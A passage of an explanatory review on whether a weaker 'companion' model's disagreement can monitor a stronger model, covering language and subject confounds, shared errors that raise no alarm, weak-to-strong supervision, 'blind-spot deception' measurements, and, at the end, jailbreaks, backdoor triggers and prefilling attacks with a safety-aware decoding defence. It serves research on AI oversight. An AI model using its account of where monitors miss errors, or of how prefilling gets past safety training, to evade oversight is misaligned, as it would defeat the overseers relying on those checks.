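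This coincidence can inflate a monitor's test results. If a test pools answers in many languages, low acceptance will correlate with wrong answers even if the score reflects only the language. The AUROC would then be respectable even though the monitor could not distinguish right answers in Japanese from wrong ones.

Sandler and colleagues explain the differences by how well the draft model fits each task. Let u be the distribution that real text in a language follows, r_p the target's average total variation distance from u, and r_q the companion's. Since acceptance is one minus the distance between p and q, the triangle inequality gives

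|acceptance − (1 − r_q)| ≤ r_p.

If the target is 0.05 away from real text and the companion is 0.40 away, acceptance must lie between 55% and 65%. In a language where the target is just as good but the companion is 0.60 away, acceptance must lie between 35% and 45%. The companion accounts for the whole drop. When the target is strong, the average acceptance rate mostly measures how weak the companion is.

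The inequality also holds with the two models swapped. If the companion is close to real text, acceptance tracks the target's distance from real text, which is what an overseer wants to know. This helps explain why most of the favourable results on wrong answers came from companions at least as accurate as their targets. For single mathematics problems, the correlation between the draft model's fit and acceptance was only 0.44, so the theory describes averages better than individual answers.

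*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to thirteen languages, from Tamazight, with about one megabyte of text in a large web collection, to Chinese, with 2.7 terabytes. The researchers tested Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 0.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 3 and 1 billion. Languages with less text tended to have higher divergence and lower acceptance. This relationship was strong for translation from English and weaker for story writing. The researchers suggest that a sentence has only a few good translations, so both models converge on them as they learn a language, whereas a story can continue in many ways. Larger Qwen draft models raised acceptance on translation in every language.

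Disagreement also varies by subject, but the subjects do not always rank in the same order. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) paired a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and measured acceptance on fifty prompts from each of four domains.

| Domain | Average acceptance probability | Target's average entropy (nats) |
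|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.565 | 1.25 |
| Code | 0.538 | 0.89 |
| Word problems | 0.532 | 0.89 |
| Algebra | 0.518 | 1.15 |

Chat had the highest acceptance, whereas plain text had the lowest in Sah's logs for a small Gemma model. Chat also had the highest entropy, so correcting for the target's uncertainty would not have removed the differences between domains. Abdellatif attributes the pattern to both models having learned the same stock conversational phrases, while the small one could not do the arithmetic needed to choose the right number. With fifty prompts per domain, the differences among the last three domains could be due to chance.

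*R2R*, the study of how to divide generation between two models, found a third order of subjects by disagreement rate. When DeepSeek's R1-1.5B read text written by the larger R1-32B, its first choice differed from the text on 6.8% of tokens in mathematics, 10.3% in code and 20.2% in general question answering. Both models had learned from a reasoning model's output, which is probably why they disagreed least on mathematics.

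A single alarm threshold would therefore flag some users far more than others, with the most false alarms for those whose languages the companion predicts least well. Suppose an operator tests 200 tokens per reply and, using Sandler and colleagues' GPT-2 rates, sets the threshold at 55.7%, two standard errors below the English average of 62.5%. If the tests are independent, about 2% of ordinary English replies would raise an alarm, compared with about 63% of ordinary Japanese replies, which average 54.5%. Longer replies would widen the gap, because each reply's rate would tend to be closer to its language's average, which is above the threshold for English and below it for Japanese.

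Retraining the companion helps only partly. Sandler and colleagues fine-tuned draft models with extra weight on the languages where those models diverged most from the target. Across five model pairs and five languages, the variance in acceptance fell by 20% on average. Paudel and colleagues trained draft models on the target's output and found that the gains carried over poorly between tasks, even within a language.

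### Greater ability

*Contrastive decoding* is a method of generating text that treats disagreement with a small model as a sign of quality. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that small models repeat themselves and wander off the subject more than large ones do. Their method runs both models and looks for tokens with the highest value of

log p(v) − log q(v),

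where p belongs to the large model and q to the small one. This is the logarithm of the token probability ratio, the same number a disagreement monitor might use as an alarm. The search considers only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's first choice.

In the paper's example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The large model assigns substantial probability to naming them again and only 10% to "1961", the correct continuation. The small model assigns even more probability to the repetition and much less to "1961", so the method scores the year much higher than the repetition.

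The limit on candidates is necessary because the ratio can also be high for nonsense tokens. In the same sentence, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion and the small model gave it less than one in ten trillion, so the log-ratio was 10.6, far above that of "1961". An alarm would be right if a target ever wrote "NetMessage" there. But the ratio is high for both the best token and one of the worst, and a monitor with access only to q cannot use the large model's confidence to tell them apart.

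Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 models and OPT models, an older Meta family, on news, encyclopedia articles and stories. Readers preferred the new method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from *nucleus sampling*, which draws from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The method worked better when the models differed more in size. According to *LightReasoner*, later work found that it also improves reasoning. So among plausible tokens, those with the highest ratio of large-model probability to small-model probability tend to be better than average. A monitor that flagged high ratios would often flag what the larger model contributes.

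R2R, a paper on routing, tested whether disagreements between R1-1.5B and R1-32B change the meaning of a sentence. Wherever the small model's first choice differed from the token in R1-32B's text, R2R substituted the small model's choice and let the large model finish the sentence. A third model compared the result with the original sentence. R2R called the difference neutral if the meaning was the same and divergent if not. The small model's first choice differed on 10.8% of tokens, but only 4.9% of all tokens were divergent. More than half of the disagreements therefore left the meaning unchanged, and the share was similar in mathematics, code and general questions.

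The divergent tokens account for most of the gap in ability. The researchers took 17 competition mathematics problems that R1-32B had solved and tried them again, using R1-32B's choices only at divergent positions and R1-1.5B's choices elsewhere. This combination solved 16. They then trained a small network to recognise divergent positions from the small model's predictions alone, so the large model does not have to run first.

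| System | Accuracy on competition mathematics | Share of tokens from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B alone | 12% | none |
| Routing trained on all differing tokens | 40% | 14.4% |
| Routing trained on divergent tokens only | 55% | 12.4% |
| R1-32B alone | 57% | all |

The labels mark where the small model departs from the large model's path, which is taken as correct. They don't measure whether the large model is right, so when it makes a mistake, a better choice by the small model would also count as a divergence.

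*RelayLLM* (2026) trains the small model to output a command that calls the large model, which generates only 1.07% of tokens. *PyroDash* (2026) uses a similar command to hand the rest of a solution to the large model. Its combined system averaged 64.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, 6.4 percentage points above the large model alone. The large model is therefore not always the better one when the two disagree, though PyroDash's small model had special training in mathematics and in when to hand over.

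### Memorised text

A large model can also assign high probability to a passage because it has memorised it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found such passages using disagreement between the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and a smaller model. They generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways: with an empty prompt, with a high starting temperature, and with snippets of web pages as prompts.

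Memorised text should have low perplexity under the model that memorised it, but so should the numbers from 1 to 100 or a repeated phrase. A smaller GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, also predicts those well, but it has less capacity for rare strings, such as a phone number that appeared on only a few pages. Dividing the logarithms of the two perplexities therefore picks out text that the large model predicts much better than the small one does. If the large model gives each correct digit of a ten-digit number a probability close to 1, and the small model gives all ten possible digits equal probability, the log-ratio of their probabilities is about 2.3 nats per digit, or 23 nats for the whole number.

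The researchers ranked the samples in several ways, took 100 from the top 1,000 of each ranking, and checked them against web searches and GPT-2's training data.

| Ranking | Empty prompt | High starting temperature | Web snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with a file-compression program | 59 | 46 | 67 |

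The figures are memorised samples per hundred. Comparison with the small model more than quadrupled the yield for samples from an empty prompt. An ordinary compression program found even more, but they were mostly common text such as licences and headlines. It found only one of the random-looking strings, such as long identifiers, while the small GPT-2 found thirteen.

Later work suggests that memorisation causes more disagreement as the size gap between the models grows. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that larger models memorise two to five times as much as smaller ones from the same family. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and concluded that much more memorised text can be extracted than researchers had thought.

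Memorised text is especially hard for a monitor to distinguish from a confident error, because in both cases the target gives a token high probability and the companion gives it low probability. The target's own confidence might identify a merely unusual wording, but it does not separate an accurate quotation from a wrong date. Some operators would want an alarm for privacy reasons when a model recites a private phone number, but in a monitor built to find wrong answers, that would be a false alarm.

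### Separating these causes from error

The easiest control is to give both models exactly the same input. The companion needs the operator's standing instructions, any documents or tool results the target received, and the same settings for length and style. Li and colleagues deliberately did the opposite, shortening the small model's context to make it disagree more with text that followed from the prompt.

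Settings alone can have a large effect on a model's scores. At each step, *DoubtLess* (2026) runs a 0.6-billion-parameter model in a brief and a verbose setting, and uses the difference between the two sets of scores to adjust those of a 32-billion-parameter model. This shortened the large model's reasoning by 31%, while applying the same adjustments to random tokens changed its length by only 1%. The small model's scores therefore differ systematically between the two settings, and a monitor prompted differently from its target would record such a difference as disagreement.

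Paraphrasing can help test whether an alarm comes from wording. A third model restates the flagged answer in several ways, and the companion scores each version. A false date should remain surprising in every version, while odd phrasing should lose its high score in at least one. Because this method requires generating text, and a paraphrase can introduce mistakes, it suits answers that have already raised an alarm. *R2R* describes a labelling procedure that takes more compute but also shows which token changed the meaning.

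To control for language and subject, an operator needs a separate baseline for each language and each kind of work, built from answers known to be right. If the answers were unchecked and the target was often wrong in one language, its mistakes in that language would count as normal. Separate baselines can equalise the rate of false alarms, but not the share of errors caught. If the companion is weak in Telugu, it will assign low probability to both right and wrong answers in Telugu, and fewer of the wrong ones will stand out.

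*Post-training*, the later stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant or a specialist, is a harder cause to control for. *FlexSpec* (2026) kept a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 draft model fixed and changed the 70-billion-parameter target. Acceptance was 72% on general text with the original target, 45% on mathematics with a version tuned for mathematics, and 18% on code with a version tuned for code. The subject changed along with the training, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Galgani and colleagues' database example isolates the effect of training better because the task stayed the same, and acceptance still fell by more than half after fine-tuning.

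Engineers treat this as a maintenance problem. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) notes that each newly tuned target normally needs a retrained draft model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that acceptance falls when the target changes quickly during *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results. For *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, the draft model was updated at every step of reinforcement learning, and acceptance kept rising.

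For a monitor, the equivalent control is a companion that has had the same post-training as the target. Intern's draft model does not quite meet this condition, because it learned to imitate the target, including its mistakes. A better companion would learn from the same examples and rewards as the target without seeing the target's output, although it would still acquire any fault that the examples teach. An experimenter can measure the control's effect by scoring the same answers with the companion before and after its post-training. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) similarly compares two versions of one model to separate the ability to follow instructions from knowledge.

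None of these controls removes the gap in ability. To test whether a score still responds to error, an experimenter can compare the same target's right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps the language, subject and difficulty constant. If the target always answers wrong, as it may with a confident error, the experimenter can change only the mistaken fact. In the example about the Second World War, the companion would score the target's sentence once with "1942" and once with "1941". If the two scores are equal, the mistake did not cause the high score for the original sentence.

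## What can a weaker model's disagreement say about a stronger one?

Suppose a target answers four-option questions with 95% accuracy, and a small companion answers the same questions with 70% accuracy. Gorbett and Jana did not directly test a companion less accurate than its target, but simple counting shows roughly what an operator should expect. Assume for now that the two models err independently, and that a model that is wrong picks one of the three wrong options at random. Out of 1,000 questions:

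- Both models are right on 665 (0.95 × 0.70), so they agree.
- The target is right and the companion wrong on 285 (0.95 × 0.30), so they disagree.
- The target is wrong and the companion right on 35 (0.05 × 0.70), so they disagree.
- Both are wrong on 15 (0.05 × 0.30). They pick the same wrong option on 5 of these and different ones on 10.

The models therefore disagree on 330 questions (33%), and the target is wrong on 45 of them. The monitor's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are right, is 45/330 (13.6%). Its *recall*, the share of the target's errors that it flags, is 45/50 (90%).

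When the target model is more accurate, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are correct. A target that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers. The monitor flags 9 of them, along with 297 right answers (990 × 0.30), so precision falls to 9/306, or 2.9%. The AUROC stays at 0.80 because the monitor still flags 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, so a developer who reported only AUROC would not notice the drop in precision.

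Shared errors are a separate problem because they raise no alarm. Suppose the companion repeats 60% of the 95% target's errors and is right on the other 40%. It then misses 30 of the target's 50 errors and flags the other 20. The companion is right on 700 questions in total, including those 20, so it is right on 680 of the 950 that the target gets right. The remaining 270 are false alarms. Precision is 20/290, or 6.9%, and recall is 40%.

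| Target's accuracy | Companion's accuracy | Errors | Alarms per 1,000 | Precision | Recall | Error rate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | independent | 330 | 13.6% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 70% | independent | 306 | 2.9% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 70% | companion repeats 60% of the target's | 290 | 6.9% | 40% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 99% | independent | 59 | 84% | 99.7% | 0.02% |

In the bottom row, the companion is stronger than its target, and its precision is six times that of the companion in the top row. Results from such pairs therefore provide little evidence about how a weak companion would perform.

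A weak companion is better at identifying answers that are probably right than answers that are wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, a reviewer who reads only the flagged third of the answers finds nine tenths of the mistakes, and 0.7% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of answers overall. But if the companion repeats 60% of the larger model's errors, 4.2% of the unflagged answers are still wrong, so an unflagged answer is only slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one.

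### When disagreement equals error

How often two models disagree can show roughly how often each is wrong, even when no one knows the right answers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random starting values, training data or data order. Two networks that each misclassify a share ε of images can disagree on any share from 0 to 2ε, but these pairs disagreed on close to ε. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different starting values and different data had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. Networks that differed only in starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%.

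Jiang and colleagues use *calibration* to explain why two copies disagree as often as one copy is wrong. A group of copies is calibrated if a class that gets a given share of their votes is the right class that same share of the time. If 90% of the copies vote "cat" on an image in a two-class problem, two copies picked at random disagree on it with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If the group is calibrated, 90% of all images with this vote split show cats, and a random copy is wrong on 10% of those. The other 10% do not show cats, and a random copy is wrong on 90% of those. The total error is 9% + 9%, again 18%. The same holds for any share of votes, so the true label in effect behaves like the vote of one more copy, and the two rates match over the whole set.

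The paper also proves that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the group's calibration error. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular, because measuring calibration requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also tested 25 image classifiers and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and worse again on images from a different source. Those are the conditions in which an operator would most want the guarantee. But the gap between error and disagreement barely changed in the same tests, so disagreement tracked error better than the theory can explain.

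For a small companion and a large target, the theory fails at an earlier step. Kirsch and Gal's shorter proof treats the second model's prediction as another draw from the same distribution as the first's. That works for two models trained with the same recipe, but not for a three-billion-parameter model and one a hundred times larger. If the target were perfect, every disagreement would be the companion's mistake. More generally, the disagreement rate can't differ from the companion's error rate by more than the target's error rate. In the opening example, this puts the disagreement rate between 25% and 35%, so it mostly measures how often the companion is wrong.

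Subtracting the companion's known error rate from the disagreement rate doesn't work well either. With independent errors, four options and a 30% companion error rate, the disagreement rate is 0.30 + 0.6 times the target's error rate. A disagreement rate of 33% then correctly implies that the target is wrong 5% of the time. But if the companion's accuracy on the new questions is 72% instead of 70%, the same formula estimates the target's error rate at 1.9% instead of 5%. In the shared-error case, where the models disagree on 29% of questions, the formula gives a negative error rate.

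### How often two models share a mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the mistakes that no disagreement monitor can flag, those in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates on false claims are a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of such false agreement is

ab + ρ √(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b)).

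When the companion is much weaker than the target, even a modest correlation between their errors can keep it from exposing most of the target's errors. If the target gets 5% of true-or-false claims wrong, the companion gets 30% wrong, and their errors are independent, they falsely agree on 1.5% of claims. The companion then exposes 70% of the target's errors, compared with 90% for four-option questions, where two wrong models can still disagree. The standard deviations of the two models' errors multiply to about 0.10, so a correlation of 0.26 raises false agreement to 4.1%, and the companion exposes only 18% of the target's errors. At a correlation of 0.35, it would expose none.

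The 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families. Those pairs had different error rates from the ones used here, so the 18% is only an illustration. Their study tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. It compared the models' stated answers with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the stated answers.

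Choosing a companion from another model family helped little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models were related. This is bad news for an operator who needs a small companion, because the number of errors that go undetected depends at least as much on the error rates as on the correlation.

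*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* studied 130 models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

That comparison covers models of similar ability, but a companion monitor is weaker than its target. A regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to 71 models gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. It predicts that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, will give the same wrong answer in 74% of the cases where both are wrong. The figure falls to 58% if one of them is instead a standard deviation below average. Chance would give 33%. So when both models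 are wrong, a weak companion is less likely than a strong one to choose the same wrong answer as a strong target.

This figure counts only questions on which both models are wrong, so it is not the share of the target's errors that the companion repeats. In the opening example, which has 15 joint errors, raising the share of those with identical wrong answers from a third to 58% would lower recall only from 90% to 83%. Recall would fall much further if the companion tended to fail on the same questions as the target, reaching 42% if it failed on all of them. That extreme may not be far-fetched, because a weak model will often fail on questions that a strong one gets wrong.

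Newer measurements mostly confirm that models share errors, but they differ on which models share the most. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than between families.

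For larger models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome nobody expected counts as an error for every forecaster. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different developers share confident errors more often than their separate error rates predict. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks between its two best performers, Claude and Gemini, while eight weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. This result covers too few tasks and top models to overturn the trend among the 130 models, but the trend may not hold for every pair of leading models.

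The format of the questions also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model in a group fails at once. On difficult science questions, this almost never happened when the models chose from a list, presumably because some model in a large group will pick the right answer by luck. It did happen when they wrote their own answers to the same questions. On open-ended work, estimates from pairwise correlations understated joint failure by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Multiple-choice results, including the arithmetic above, may therefore make a companion look more useful than it would be on written work.

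Small models can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A companion with this preference would flag some of the target's correct answers because of their letter.

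Shared errors raise no alarms, so an operator can't use alarms to count them. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no labels. Both models judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above it. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true claim. The check then establishes a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four errors, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the experiments, the check confirmed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in stated answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

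### Students that outperform their teachers

*Weak-to-strong generalization* uses a weak model as a teacher instead of a monitor. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the student can become more accurate than its teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* repeats the experiment with four teachers of one to three billion parameters and three students of seven to nine billion, on fifteen language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training. The teachers, which had already trained on correct answers for each task, averaged 79.2%. Students trained on the teachers' labels reached 82.5%, and students trained on correct answers reached 86.3%. Training on the teachers' labels therefore closed almost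 half of the gap between the teachers and the students trained on correct answers (3.3 of 7.1 points).

The same results give an indirect measure of how often a small model is right when a better one is wrong. The paper estimates that fully combining the knowledge of the teacher and the student trained on correct answers would give 89.2% accuracy. The student, the stronger model here, got 13.7% of questions wrong, and the teacher got 20.8% wrong. If the 89.2% counts every question that at least one of them answered correctly, only the teacher was right on 2.9% of questions and only the student on 10.0%. For questions with two options, disagreement would then catch 21% of the student's errors, and 22% of the alarms would be correct. With independent errors and the same accuracies, those figures would be 79% and 38%, so shared errors reduce the proportion of errors caught by almost three quarters.

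Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less similar to their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. When the teacher was wrong and a student trained on correct answers would have been right, students trained on the teacher's labels were right 72% of the time, so they did not simply copy the teacher.

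### Why disagreement can measure success

Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, a student's gain over its teacher is at least as large as the disagreement between them. To illustrate this *misfit theorem*, suppose a teacher and a student each give the probability that a claim is true, for two paraphrases of it. The correct probability is 0.9 for both, but the teacher gives 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The student's internal representation does not distinguish the paraphrases, so it must give both the same probability, and the closest it can get to the teacher's probabilities is 0.7.

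The teacher's average squared error is (0² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.08, and the student's is 0.2² = 0.04. The average squared difference between student and teacher is also 0.04, so the student's error is exactly the teacher's error minus their disagreement. The student improved on the teacher because it could not reproduce the teacher's inconsistency.

The theorem says that the student's error is never more than the teacher's error minus their disagreement, provided that three things hold:

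- The set of functions the student can learn is *convex*, which means that a blend of any two of them is also in the set.
- The correct function is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

When the student is the closest point to the teacher in a convex set that contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

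The theorem doesn't help with a mistake that the student can reproduce. If the teacher had given 0.5 for both paraphrases, the student would have learned 0.5 for both, so there would be no disagreement and no gain.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, prove a version for KL divergence. Writing p for the student's distribution, q for the teacher's and u for the correct one, it says

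KL(u‖p) ≤ KL(u‖q) − KL(p‖q).

The student must train by minimising KL(p‖q), whereas the usual training loss corresponds to KL(q‖p). In the paraphrase example, a student minimising KL(p‖q) would settle on 0.75. The teacher's average error is 0.184 nats and the student's is 0.072, and the difference of 0.112 again equals their disagreement. Yao and colleagues consider a student that keeps its representation fixed and trains only its last layer. Limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth add error terms that weaken the guarantee.

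KL(p‖q) is also a score that a disagreement monitor might use as an alarm. If an operator trained a target under these conditions and kept the teacher as its companion, a higher average score would guarantee a larger improvement over the teacher. Contrastive decoding uses a similar relation when it favours tokens with a high ratio of p to q.

Most targets do not meet the conditions. Fine-tuning a whole network does not give a convex set of functions, and a target that never learned from its companion falls outside the theorem altogether. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a bound that needs none of these conditions. The student's squared error can be as high as

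(√teacher's error + √disagreement)².

In the paraphrase example, where the teacher's error is 0.08 and the disagreement is 0.04, the upper limit is 0.23, almost three times the teacher's error, and the same argument gives a lower limit of 0.007. The same amount of disagreement could therefore come from a target that is nearly perfect or one that is much worse than its companion, and an operator can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Low disagreement is more informative. Yao and colleagues show that the difference between the two models' errors shrinks to zero as the disagreement does, so a target that always matched a weak companion would be about as inaccurate as the companion.

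### Confident errors in a weak model's blind spots

Osooli and colleagues also looked for cases where a strong model is confidently wrong and its weak teacher is uncertain. The teacher and student were Llama models with three billion and eight billion parameters. The researchers used two datasets of paired replies in which people had marked the less harmful reply. They trained the teacher on 5,000 human labels, then used it to label another 5,000 pairs for the student. They tested both models on a further 5,000 pairs. They tried four combinations of training methods on each dataset, for a total of eight settings.

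A model's confidence was a number between 0 and 1, based on how much more probable it rated the reply that people preferred. The researchers counted an error by the student as "blind-spot deception" if the student's confidence was below 0.25 and the teacher's was between 0.25 and 0.75. The name overstates what they measured, because the test does not check for intent to mislead. These cases made up 0.2% to 46% of the student's errors, depending on the setting. The best predictor was how much the student's confidence varied when the researchers repeated the labelling, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. The paper calls this result exploratory, and eight points are too few to support a much stronger claim.

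The students were also weak at the task, getting 47% to 56% of the test pairs wrong, about the same as random guessing. In the setting with the most blind-spot errors, the reported standard deviation of the student's confidence (0.117) is too small to fit the number of confident errors reported for the same model. The study is therefore weak evidence about capable models that surpass their overseers.

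Its second measure, which adds the cases where both models were confidently wrong, is more useful for a disagreement monitor. In six of the eight settings, these added cases outnumbered the blind-spot cases. When both models were trained with reinforcement learning on one dataset, for example, 7% of the student's errors were in the teacher's blind spots and another 23% were confident errors that both models made. A monitor that compared the two models' preferences would get only a faint signal from the 7%, because the teacher had no clear preference, and probably none from the 23%.

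### Critics, scorers and copies

Because raw disagreement carries so little information about a much stronger target, some researchers give the weak model a different job. The most familiar is judging the target's answers, but this has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever it would have answered differently. Judges also overestimated less accurate models that shared their mistakes.

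A weak model's criticism can improve a stronger model's answer even when the weak model can't answer the question correctly itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as general as a reminder that a condition was missing. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic that could solve only 40% of them by itself raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

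Some of this gain probably comes from the second attempt and not from the critic's insight. The tests cannot separate the two because they did not include a target that revised its answer without a critique. On the instruction test, the target met the requirements in at least one of sixteen attempts 77.8% of the time alone and 90.8% of the time with critiques. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. On the science questions, though, misleading critiques lowered the target's score with four attempts to 68.2%, from 74.7% when it worked alone.

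A critique adds a reason to a disagreement score, which the target or a human reviewer can check. But the method relies on the target to use the criticism well, so it suits a target that makes honest mistakes better than one that deliberately misbehaves. Jin and colleagues also use critiques to train the target, keeping only those that led to an answer they already knew to be correct. An overseer can't apply this filter to questions that nobody can answer.

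A trained scorer learns from examples which signals tend to accompany failure. Singh and colleagues trained such classifiers so that small models could check GPT-4's text. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accepted, which raw disagreement can't do. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's, and an ordinary probe for truth did better than either. So the detector seems to have worked by judging the claims more accurately, not by recognising a pattern in how the two models agree.

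If a scorer's examples of misbehaviour all come from a model fine-tuned to misbehave, and its examples of good behaviour all come from the original model, it may learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of misbehaviour. It would be better to take the good examples from a model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses copying a powerful model's abilities into a model that people have more reason to trust. Developers would start with a relatively weak model that they are confident is not seriously misaligned, and train it to imitate the powerful model on a carefully chosen set of tasks, leaving out any examples of bad behaviour they can find. The article proposes using the copy in place of the original, and offers arguments but no experiments. If the copy were used as a companion instead, it would have much of the target's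 ability, which would remove many of the false alarms in the opening example. It might still disagree when the target behaved in a way that the developers had filtered out of the copy's training data.

The copy may learn the original's bad tendencies. According to Redwood Research, some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out, and even harmless ones may carry enough information about the original to pass those tendencies on. The companion would then assign high probability to the target's misbehaviour. Redwood Research suggests questioning the copy during training, once it can recognise bad examples but before it has acquired the tendency to hide them. This isn't possible with a fixed companion that only scores text.

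### The case for a weak companion

The main argument for accepting a weak companion despite its poor precision is that it is easier to trust. Redwood Research thinks it reasonable to assume that models trained only to predict text, and not much more powerful than today's, are not coherently misaligned. A small model of that kind is also easier to study, and an outside auditor can run it without depending on the target's developer. It would have difficulty deceiving an operator, because it would have to recognise the target's misconduct and then assign high probabilities to the right tokens without producing any text of its own. A companion as capable as the target might manage that, and might also have learned the same bad behaviour from similar training.

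However, a companion that can't deceive may still be easy to fool, and its trustworthiness doesn't reduce the 285 false alarms, which come from questions it can't answer. A weak but trustworthy companion is a more attractive choice when recognising a fault takes less ability than doing the task. For example, a small model that can't repair a large program may still give a very low probability to a command that deletes the program's backups.

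## Can disagreement expose jailbreaks and backdoors?

Refusing a harmful request takes far less ability than carrying it out, so a weak companion should be relatively good at spotting when the target should have refused. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase or subject. In both cases, the target assigns high probability to text it would normally avoid. The companion will disagree only if the prompt or the poisoned training data has not affected it in the same way.

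### A small model trained to refuse

Safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with "I cannot" goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker exploits this by writing the opening of a harmful answer and having the model continue it.

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) defend models with 7 to 13 billion parameters against this attack using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model. They first trained TinyLlama to refuse even after a harmful opening. The larger models had no such training.

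TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, as in speculative decoding, but the system checks them against a blend of the two models' distributions, p + α(q − p), where α is the companion's weight. It switches between two ways of blending:

- *Intersection*, the normal scheme, uses α = 0.3 for the Llama 2 targets, so the blend is 70% target and 30% companion. The candidates are tokens that rank high with both models. If these leave out all of the target's top few choices, the system uses the target's ten most likely tokens instead.
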